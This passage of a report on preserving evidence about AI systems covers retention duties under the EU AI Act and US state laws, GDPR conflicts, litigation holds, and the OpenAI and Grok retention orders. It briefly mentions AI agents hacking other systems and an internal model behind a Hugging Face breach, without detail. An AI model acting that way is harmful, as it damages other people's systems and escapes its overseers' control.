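In its November review, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" how much Anthropic's AI development had sped up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have discovered this from the public version alone. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates.

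Under the terms set out in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their AI development too.

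McCandlish also said that this work began well before the new arrangement for embedded evaluators and is separate from it. The November review therefore doesn't show how the employee-like terms will work when METR and Anthropic disagree about a redaction.

It also does not cover incidents in which AI agents hacked other systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's work on those incidents as a separate investigation. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on an incident at Anthropic. This is weak evidence that no such report existed, because the list also omits the published OpenAI investigation.

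Under the new arrangement, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. Unless their agreement says otherwise, the records they examine will presumably stay on Anthropic's systems when they leave. METR could ask Anthropic to preserve the material behind each published finding for a fixed number of years, so that another investigator or a court could examine it.

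## Laws that require records to be kept

Unlike an agreement with a developer, which binds only the people who signed it, a statute applies to every company within its scope. The European Union (EU) and several US states now require AI companies or their customers to keep certain records. Most of these requirements cover documents about a system, such as safety plans and test reports, and few cover records of what the system did on a particular day.

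### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies its strictest record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

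None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It also confirmed that a system first sold before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and that the exemption covers new copies of the same model. A provider that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore go on selling it for years without keeping any of the records described below. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

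**Logs.** Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and that help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. A hiring tool's log might contain times and error codes but neither the application nor the score. A regulator could well find such a log inadequate, but the Act doesn't make this clear, and the technical standards that should supply the detail are late.

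Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose makes that appropriate. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control, so investigators need to find out whether a tool ran on the provider's servers or the customer's. The Act doesn't specify when the six months begin. The natural reading is that the period runs separately for each log entry from the day the system made it, so a system in service for two years may have only its last six months of logs.

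**Documentation.** Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation, quality-management records and declaration of conformity for ten years after it puts the system on the market or into service. The technical documentation describes the system's design and its training and testing methods, and includes dated and signed test reports. Withdrawing the system doesn't shorten or restart the ten years. Each EU country must also decide how the documents will remain available to its authorities if a provider goes bankrupt or closes.

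According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider, which has the most to lose, therefore gets an early chance to change the system. Article 73 partly limits this. After reporting the incident, the provider must investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

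Article 73 is the closest thing in the Act to a rule against disturbing evidence, but it is fairly weak. A provider must notify the authorities before making changes that could affect the evidence, but it doesn't need their permission, so an authority that wants an untouched copy must act quickly. The rule concerns changes made during an investigation, so it may not cover a routine update or a retirement planned months earlier. It is also limited to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Article 73 has technically applied since 2 August 2026, but it can have had little effect so far.

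### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires the developer to document the model, covering how it was trained and tested and the results of its evaluation, to keep the documentation up to date, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The developer must also give a different set of documents to companies that build products on the model. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

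Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets no retention period for technical documentation. However, most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who has to keep a copy for ten years after the model's release. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The last dated GPT-4o snapshots should be retired by then, so OpenAI may never have to produce this documentation for that model.

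The AI Office's code of practice fills in some of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a signatory can use it to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. The code contains three commitments on retention:

| Record | Minimum period under the code | Which developers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of the model's documentation | Ten years after release | Signatories of the transparency chapter |
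| Records of safety tests and risk management | Ten years | Signatories of the safety chapter, for models with systemic risk |
| Records of serious incidents | Five years | Signatories of the safety chapter, for models with systemic risk |

The first period comes from A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, and the other two come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Keeping superseded documents helps anyone investigating an older model, because otherwise a developer could overwrite a description that had turned out to be wrong.

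The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures. It also requires a description of how the model fits into AI systems, so developers should have a record of at least part of the surrounding software. For each relevant evaluation, signatories give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the Office can ask for many more. A developer that deleted the rest might be unable to comply, so there is a reason to keep raw outputs even though the code doesn't plainly require it.

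### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, as well as a transparency report for each new model.

The laws let developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents, but developers must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has applied this rule since 1 January 2026. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely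 with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

New York nearly required much more. Legislators passed a bill in June 2025 that would have made developers keep safety test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests, both while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes when she signed the bill that December, and an amendment of 27 March 2026 replaced the whole text and dropped this requirement. The state's financial regulator, which will run the new oversight office, can still write rules requiring further reporting or publication, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

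Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. They must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". An audit examines the company's compliance in general, so it isn't clear which model's retirement starts the five years. If any frontier model counts, a developer that always has one deployed could never discard a report.

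Under SB 315, the auditor may end up with no evidence of its own. The law gives it access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can forbid it to take notes or make copies, and can require it to work on the developer's premises.

Another weakness of the Illinois and California laws is that their penalties don't cover failing to keep the unredacted records. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for failures in publishing, reporting or auditing, for false statements, or for breaching the company's own framework. In the EU, a provider or deployer that fails to keep required logs or documents can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

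Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since the leading developers will operate in all three states. However, Pozza, Scott and White note that the federal administration wants a single national law to replace state ones, and Congress could displace the state duties before the first five-year period ends.

### Laws on automated decisions

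Colorado and California regulate organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required businesses to keep impact assessments for at least three years after they last used a high-risk system. In May 2026, before the Act's main duties took effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit, and it requires records that show compliance to be kept for at least three years. The state attorney general enforces it. Many published guides still describe the 2024 Act, so anyone using a guide to Colorado's rules should check which law it describes.

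California's employment regulations go furthest in protecting evidence of individual decisions. Since 1 October 2025, employers have had to keep applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years after the record is made or the employment decision is taken, whichever is later. That data includes the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to customise it for the employer. Once an employer knows that someone has filed a complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case ends.

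| Law | In force | Records | Minimum period | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Unredacted safety documents | 5 years | The public sees redacted versions |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Unredacted safety documents | 5 years | The public sees redacted versions |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Unredacted safety documents; audit reports | 5 years; deployment plus 5 years for audits | The auditor sees everything it needs; the public and the state see redacted versions |
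| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Records that show compliance | 3 years | The attorney general |
| California employment rules | 1 October 2025 | Applications, criteria, system inputs and outputs | 4 years | The Civil Rights Department and, in a lawsuit, the parties |

### The conflict with data-protection law

Logs often contain personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may keep data that identifies people only for as long as they need it, and must often erase it when those people ask. The Omnibus leaves the GDPR in full force alongside the AI Act, so companies have to comply with both.

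Under the GDPR, an organisation can refuse to erase data that EU or national law requires it to keep, or that it needs for a legal claim. If a rejected job applicant asks for erasure after two months, the employer can keep the log entry until the six-month minimum has passed. But the log duty doesn't justify keeping other copies of the applicant's data, such as the CV in a recruiter's inbox.

Article 19's six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data-protection law. This exception could in theory allow a shorter period, but the GDPR sets no fixed periods, so it is more likely to limit what goes into a log and how long a company can keep it beyond six months. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, recommends that companies log only what Article 12's purposes require and replace names with codes where they can. This protects privacy, but the log becomes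 hard to use if the company loses or deletes the key that links codes to people.

The AI Act requires providers to delete one kind of evidence. To test a system for bias, a provider may need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health. The Omnibus permits using such data under strict conditions, including that the provider delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. After that, an auditor can read the test report but can't repeat the calculation on the same data.

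Laws outside the EU aren't grounds for refusing erasure under the GDPR, so an employer also subject to California's four-year rule can't cite that rule when an applicant asks for their record to be erased. The employer would have to show that it needs the record for a possible legal claim, which is plausible for a recent rejection but harder to argue for every applicant over four years.

Under Article 18 of the GDPR (unrelated to Article 18 of the AI Act), someone who needs their data for a legal claim can also require an organisation to keep the data but restrict its use, even when the organisation no longer needs it. A user in the EU who has received harmful advice from a chatbot could send such a request straight away, without a lawyer or a court. The request covers only that person's own data and has to arrive before routine deletion.

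### A hiring system withdrawn on 14 June 2029

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications. Its only customer, an employer with offices in Dublin and San Francisco, starts using the tool on 1 March 2028, the day it goes on the market. The tool ranks its last applicants on the morning of 14 June 2029, and the company withdraws it later that day. On 29 June the San Francisco office rejects the last of its applicants. The table gives the first day on which each record may be deleted, assuming that nobody has complained or sued.

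| Record | Who must keep it | First day it may lawfully be gone |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and working software | Nobody | 14 June 2029 |
| Dublin log entry from 1 March 2028 | Whoever controls the log | 2 September 2028 |
| Dublin log entry from 14 June 2029 | Whoever controls the log | 15 December 2029 |
| Technical documentation and test reports | The company | 2 March 2038 |
| San Francisco applications, scores and criteria | The employer | 30 June 2033 for the last rejection |
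| Sensitive data from bias tests | Nobody | The company must delete it once it has corrected the bias |

The San Francisco date is four years after the last rejection, because the rejection came later than the ranking. The ten-year period for the technical documentation starts with the sale in 2028, so it ends less than nine years after the withdrawal.

If the tool had gone on the market in November 2027 and its design had not changed since, the EU log and documentation duties would not apply. The California date would not change.

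In Ireland, a rejected applicant normally has six months to bring a discrimination claim, but can have up to twelve with good reason. A log kept for only six months could be gone by the time a late claim is allowed. The employer could therefore justify keeping its Dublin logs for a year, and there is a good argument that the AI Act's "appropriate" period for a hiring tool should be at least that long. No court or regulator has decided this yet, because the duty hasn't started to apply.

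If the company withdrew the tool because it was unlawfully rejecting women, the discrimination would probably count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of fundamental-rights law. The company would have to report it and inform the authorities before altering the model to investigate the cause. But if the company deleted the model a month after the investigation ended, neither Article 73 nor Article 18 would clearly forbid it.

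### What the laws leave out

**Weights and working systems.** None of these laws requires a developer to keep a model's weights or a runnable version of the system. The state laws mention weights mainly to make developers protect them from theft. The AI Act borrows heavily from product-safety law, which works well for toys and lifts because inspectors can usually obtain a toy or lift after the manufacturer stops selling it. Customers of a hosted model, however, have no copy for an inspector to examine.

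EU regulators have strong powers to examine a system that still exists. The Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and the AI Office can order companies under its supervision to provide access to their systems or retain "all data and documents" it considers necessary. Whether model weights count as data for this purpose is untested. The AI Office can also act on an infringement for up to five years after it ends, but routine logs could be deleted four and a half years before that period runs out.

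A general chatbot is normally not a high-risk system, even if it gives someone dangerous medical advice, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't require anyone to keep the conversation. The developer has to document the model but may delete the chat on its own schedule. The state laws on frontier models don't require it to keep conversations either.

A business that puts a chatbot to a high-risk use, such as an employer that sets up ChatGPT to rank job applicants, may itself become the provider of a high-risk system and have to document it and keep logs. Normally the original developer would then have to supply technical documentation and help. The Omnibus excuses a developer that has clearly specified that its system is not for high-risk use, which it can do with a sentence in its terms. The employer would then have to give the regulator documents about a model it knows little about.

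**Internal models.** The AI Act doesn't cover research and testing before a product's release. Its duty to report serious incidents applies once a developer has put a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An internal model was behind most of the breach, so OpenAI probably had no duty under the Act to keep its transcripts. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish such records.

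The state laws cover internal use, but only through summaries. Large developers in California, New York and Illinois send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. Reports of critical safety incidents are also brief. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It doesn't require the developer to attach or preserve the underlying logs. An incident that causes no death, injury or catastrophic harm often won't qualify.

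Under these laws, records mostly go to regulators. In the EU, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through the market regulator. A person affected by a high-risk system's decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and can request a copy of their own data under the GDPR. Researchers and journalists have no comparable right to logs or technical documentation. The main exception is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. This might extend to a chatbot built into one of them. Researchers can obtain only the data the company still has.

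In the United States, members of the public can read the redacted documents. They can't obtain the incident reports through public-records requests in Illinois or, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, in New York. Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports and any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state. SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Someone suing a developer for negligence could still ask the court to order the developer to produce an audit report it was required to keep.

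## Court orders and regulators' retention orders

The record-keeping laws rarely require companies to keep ordinary chatbot conversations, but a lawsuit can. In the United States, a company that expects to be sued must stop deleting relevant records, and a judge can order it to do so. In the European Union, regulators can order some companies to keep records without first opening an investigation.

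### When the duty to preserve begins

US courts expect a party to keep evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. In *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that the duty begins when a party has notice that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to a future case. A credible letter threatening to sue usually triggers the duty. A company under this duty must impose a legal hold, which suspends routine deletion of the relevant records. The duty also applies to the person suing, so a user who plans to sue over a chatbot's advice must not delete the chats or close the account.

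The duty covers records in a party's "possession, custody, or control". Federal courts disagree about what control means. Courts in New York include records that a company has the practical ability to obtain, while courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally require a legal right to obtain them. The difference can matter when a developer stores a business customer's chats. In the copyright litigation described below, OpenAI said it did not have possession, custody or control of ChatGPT Enterprise logs, according to the publishers suing it, who filed jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026). Anyone who needs logs of a workplace chatbot should therefore write to the employer as well as the developer.

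Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. It applies only if a party should have kept the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as barring the party from relying on the data that survived. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. Carelessness isn't enough, as the federal appeals court in New York confirmed in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025). If the judge finds intent, the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against the party.

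Under a separate provision, Rule 37(b), courts can punish someone for disobeying a court order without proof of that intent. Someone who has obtained an order is therefore better protected than one who has only sent a letter.

### What an outsider can do

The first step is a preservation letter to the company's legal department. It should identify the account, the dates and times with time zone, the model name and any request identifiers. It should also list the records to keep, including the text, hidden reasoning, filter scores, routing logs and the system prompt in use. If the dispute may depend on why the system behaved as it did, the letter should also ask for the model snapshot and its surrounding software. The sender should keep proof of delivery. For API traffic, the letter usually has to arrive within 30 days of the request.

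A narrow preservation letter is much harder to refuse than a broad one. On 23 January 2024, less than a month after suing OpenAI, *The New York Times* reminded the company to keep all documents about its models' output. OpenAI later told the court that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned the newspaper's content. It could not easily make that objection to a letter asking it to keep one account's conversations from one afternoon.

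A preservation letter shows that the company knew a lawsuit was likely, but it doesn't compel the company to do anything, so it has little force if the sender has no plausible claim. A researcher who only wants to check a finding can't create a legal duty by sending one, though the company may agree to help.

A patient suing a clinic over its chatbot, for example, needs a subpoena to obtain records from the chatbot's developer if the developer is not a defendant. Sanctions under Rule 37(e) do not apply to evidence lost by outsiders to the case. If nobody expects to sue the developer, it generally has no duty to keep records for other people's disputes until it receives a subpoena. A federal subpoena requires a pending case, but federal Rule 27 provides a narrow procedure for preserving evidence before a suit. Some states also allow limited requests for evidence before a suit.

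The Stored Communications Act bars email and similar services from giving private litigants the contents of messages, even under subpoena, unless a sender or recipient consents. Whether this covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled, but a user can largely avoid the problem by consenting in writing. The Act also lets police and prosecutors, without a judge's approval, require providers to preserve an account's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90. A family that reports a death to the police can ask them to send such a request.

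If the company won't confirm that it has stopped deleting evidence, the remaining step is to ask a judge for a preservation order. Judges usually weigh the risk that the evidence will disappear, the harm its loss would cause, and the burden of keeping it. A copy of a company's 30-day deletion schedule strongly supports the first point.

| Route | Who can use it | What it achieves | Main weakness |
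|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation letter | Anyone with a plausible claim | Puts the company on notice | The company may ignore it |
| Request for documents in a lawsuit | A party, against another party | Requires the company to hand over relevant records | Often comes months after the events |
| Subpoena | A party, against an outsider to the case | Reaches a developer that nobody has sued | Normally needs a pending case |
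| Preservation order | A party who persuades a judge | Exposes the company to sanctions for disobedience | Can't recover what has gone |
| Access request | The person the data is about | Obtains a copy without a lawsuit | Covers only that person's data |
| Regulator's retention order | A regulator with the power | Stops deletion without a lawsuit | Outsiders usually can't see the records |

### The OpenAI log orders

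The best-known preservation order for chatbot records came from *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 27 December 2023. The Times and other publishers that later sued wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the conversation logs were the most direct evidence of this. They asked the court for a preservation order in January 2025, about a year after the Times's letter.

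On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order overrode users' deletions and OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule. It affected ordinary ChatGPT users and most API customers, but not Enterprise or Edu customers or those with zero data retention. Sidney Stein, the district judge in the case, rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

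The duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside and continue saving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. It may therefore still have copies of chats that users deleted between mid-May and late September 2025, which it would normally have erased on schedule.

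The parties also argued about how much of the existing archive the publishers could see. OpenAI compresses old conversations for long-term storage, so only details such as the creation date remain searchable. OpenAI (2025) told Judge Stein in an objection that it would have to decompress billions of chats to find every one that mentioned the newspaper. The parties agreed to use a sample instead.

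The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked Wang to order 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but eventually accepted OpenAI's figure. In August 2025 they chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began to decompress them and remove identifying details.

The sample size mattered because relevant chats were rare. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would match their requests, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million, or 1,200 to 7,200 in a sample of 120 million. At the lower estimate, the margin of error on the rate would be about 14% of the rate itself with the smaller sample and 6% with the larger one.

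In October the publishers demanded all 20 million conversations in the sample. OpenAI proposed to search the sample for chats related to their articles and hand over only those. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI had already promised the whole sample. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of it, and she refused to reconsider. She also ordered OpenAI to give the sample to the authors suing in a related class action, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025). Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

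### Users' privacy and the safeguards

OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' articles. People use ChatGPT to draft letters to partners, ask about their immigration status and manage their money, and the people whose chats were in the sample had no say in the case. OpenAI also cited research showing that people can sometimes be identified from supposedly anonymous data. After software removes a name from a chat, the text may still describe an illness, an employer and a small town.

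Some users tried to object on their own behalf. Aidan Hunt, for example, asked to join the case in 2025, arguing that the preservation order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang denied the request, noting that the order required a private company to keep records for a limited purpose in litigation.

According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang relied on three safeguards: the sample had reduced tens of billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order already restricted how the parties could use evidence. She also found that chats that did not reproduce the publishers' work could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

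OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, an appeals court decision about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein thought the comparison was weak because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He added that no case OpenAI cited required a judge to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure.

OpenAI's proposal to use search terms, a common way to handle large collections of documents, would have protected many more people. But the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search to find every relevant chat, including those that paraphrased an article without naming it. A complete sample lets the other side measure what a search missed. OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, for example, missed most of the relevant activity.

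Users' protection also depends on who can see the data later. Stein's ruling doesn't make the chats public, but each additional group of plaintiffs with access adds people and computers that could leak them.

### Evidence the orders did not save

The sample leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. People who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall may be more likely than others to delete the conversation, so the sample could understate how often this happened.

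On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for losing or withholding evidence. They allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs and billions of consumer chats after the first lawsuit. They also allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, including more than a million selected for the sample. OpenAI replaced these with other conversations, and replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers' expert says the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online.

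They also complain that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs on at least 24 occasions. This claim is weaker under Rule 37(e) because OpenAI could decompress the sample, so compression made the evidence expensive to search but did not destroy it.

The sample OpenAI first handed over in December 2025 contained over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but some of the publishers' own names and web domains were still missing.

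The publishers later learned that OpenAI already had 78 million chats, with identifying details removed by June 2023, and a smaller set of 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text. OpenAI then said that the set of 78 million had been available for inspection since April 2025, on a computer it had provided for examining training data.

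These are one side's allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson called them "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade users' privacy (*OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI opposed the motion on 14 August and denied that it had breached the order or misrepresented its ability to search its data (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). Redactions hide much of the testimony that the publishers rely on. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

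The publishers may find it hard to prove that OpenAI deleted chats to destroy evidence, because it had promised users that it would delete them. Their argument is stronger for the chats they had already selected, because OpenAI knew exactly which ones they needed. Its ordinary duty to keep those chats did not end when the court lifted the broader order in September 2025.

Anyone seeking logs in another case can avoid some of these problems by asking early for a written list of every dataset that contains relevant conversations, including copies the company made for its own research. They should also ask what each field in the logs means, since OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all of them. If the inspection rules allow it, they should keep their own work outside the company's machines. In November 2024 the publishers reported that OpenAI engineers had erased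 the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines supplied for inspecting training data.

### The Grok retention order

On 8 January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social network X to keep all internal documents and data relating to its chatbot, Grok, until the end of the year. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had asked Grok to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

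The European Commission ordered X to retain all documents relating to Grok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 72 allows the Commission to require these platforms to retain documents it considers necessary for assessing their compliance. The Commission can fine a platform that disobeys up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover. It had not yet opened an investigation into Grok when it made the order, which The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* described as preventive.

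The order extended one from January 2025 that covered the system that recommends posts to users, according to Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records*. The Commission was then examining claims that X had promoted far-right content before the German elections. The January 2025 order was due to end on 31 December 2025, and the Commission announced the extension on 8 January. A retention order with a fixed end date can expire during an inquiry, so the regulator has to keep renewing it.

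On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok's use on X, but it had not reached a decision by early December. It had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but over X's verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. That was still X's only fine under the Act, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

The Commission does not appear to have announced a second extension by early December 2026. Unless it has extended the order privately or extends it before 31 December, the specific duty to keep the Grok records will lapse while the investigation is still open. The Commission can issue a new order at any time, but this would not restore anything X deleted in between.

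The order required X to keep records but not to hand them over, so the Commission still has to request whatever it needs and rely on X to have kept everything. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 in a separate criminal inquiry. A search lets investigators take copies themselves, but it requires a suspected crime and may not reach data held in another country.

The Commission could use this power because Grok was built into a very large platform. The power does not cover a stand-alone chatbot that the Commission has not designated as a platform or search engine. For companies and systems that the AI Office supervises, the alternative may be its power under the AI Act to order companies to retain data.

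### Families seeking logs, and requests for one's own data

In lawsuits over deaths, much can depend on who controls the account. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, his parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. Their lawsuit against OpenAI that August quoted the conversations at length. OpenAI replied that the parents had quoted selectively, and it filed fuller transcripts under seal. Because both sides had the text, they could argue about what it meant rather than whether it existed.

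Other families have had less access to chat records. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI in December and said the company had declined to provide the full chat history. Much of what the public knew came from videos of the chats that Soelberg had posted online. Adams was not the account holder, so her estate could not simply log in or consent on his behalf.

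Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died in 2024 after using Character.AI. She told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see his last messages because the company claimed they were confidential trade secrets. Even if such a claim succeeded, a court could still let her lawyers see the messages under a protective order.

Relatives who can lawfully open the account should export the conversations, photograph the settings and leave everything in place. Deleting the account to stop reminders or charges could start the 30-day countdown. If they can't open it, they should send a preservation letter before trying to settle who has the right to the data, because that can take months.

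A living user can often get records without a lawyer. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, normally free of charge. The organisation has one month to reply, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. California residents have a similar right, and businesses have 45 days to reply, which they can extend by another 45.

An access request can usefully cover more than the chats. Filter scores and notes about a user are probably also personal data, since they concern an identifiable person, although a company may withhold details that would reveal trade secrets or information about others. The system prompt and the model's weights are generally not the user's personal data, so an access request won't obtain them.

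An access request doesn't automatically pause routine deletion, and a reply due within a month may arrive after a 30-day retention period has ended. Users in the EU should therefore send a request to restrict deletion with their access request. In the United Kingdom it is a crime to destroy data to avoid disclosing it to someone who has asked for it, but ordinary scheduled deletion may be a defence.

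The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, and each country can make its own rules. France, for example, lets people leave instructions about their data and gives heirs limited rights. In the United States, an executor's access depends on state law, the company's terms and any choice the user made while alive.

### Whether an order has covered a model itself

No publicly reported court or regulator's order appears to have specifically required a developer to keep a model's weights or a working copy. Wang's preservation order covered output logs. The Commission's order covered "all internal documents and data" relating to Grok, which could include weights on a broad reading, but the Commission has not publicly said so. The order was also addressed to X, while xAI develops the models. xAI stopped offering Grok 3 and Grok 4 through its API in May 2026, during the period the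 order covered. That did not necessarily involve deleting anything, but the Commission could test the models again only if a copy was kept.

Existing US rules may already be broad enough to let a party test an old model. Federal Rule 34 lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" data in the other side's possession, and running a model is arguably a way of testing it. In the copyright case, OpenAI had to let the publishers search its training data on computers in a controlled room in San Francisco. A judge could allow the tests under similar conditions, without giving anyone a copy of the weights.

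Keeping a model would also avoid the main objection to keeping logs, because model weights don't contain millions of private conversations. A model can still reproduce personal details it memorised in training, and its theft would harm the developer. The order should therefore leave the weights on secure systems and limit who may run them. The request should name the snapshot and include its surrounding software.

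The better-known orders about models have required developers to destroy them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete facial-recognition models built with improperly obtained photos. *The New York Times* asked in its original complaint for the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporated its articles. Granting that request before other cases had finished could destroy evidence that users suing over the same models still needed. A judge could instead require the developer to stop using the model but keep a sealed copy until the related cases end.

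## Keeping a retired model so that it can be run again

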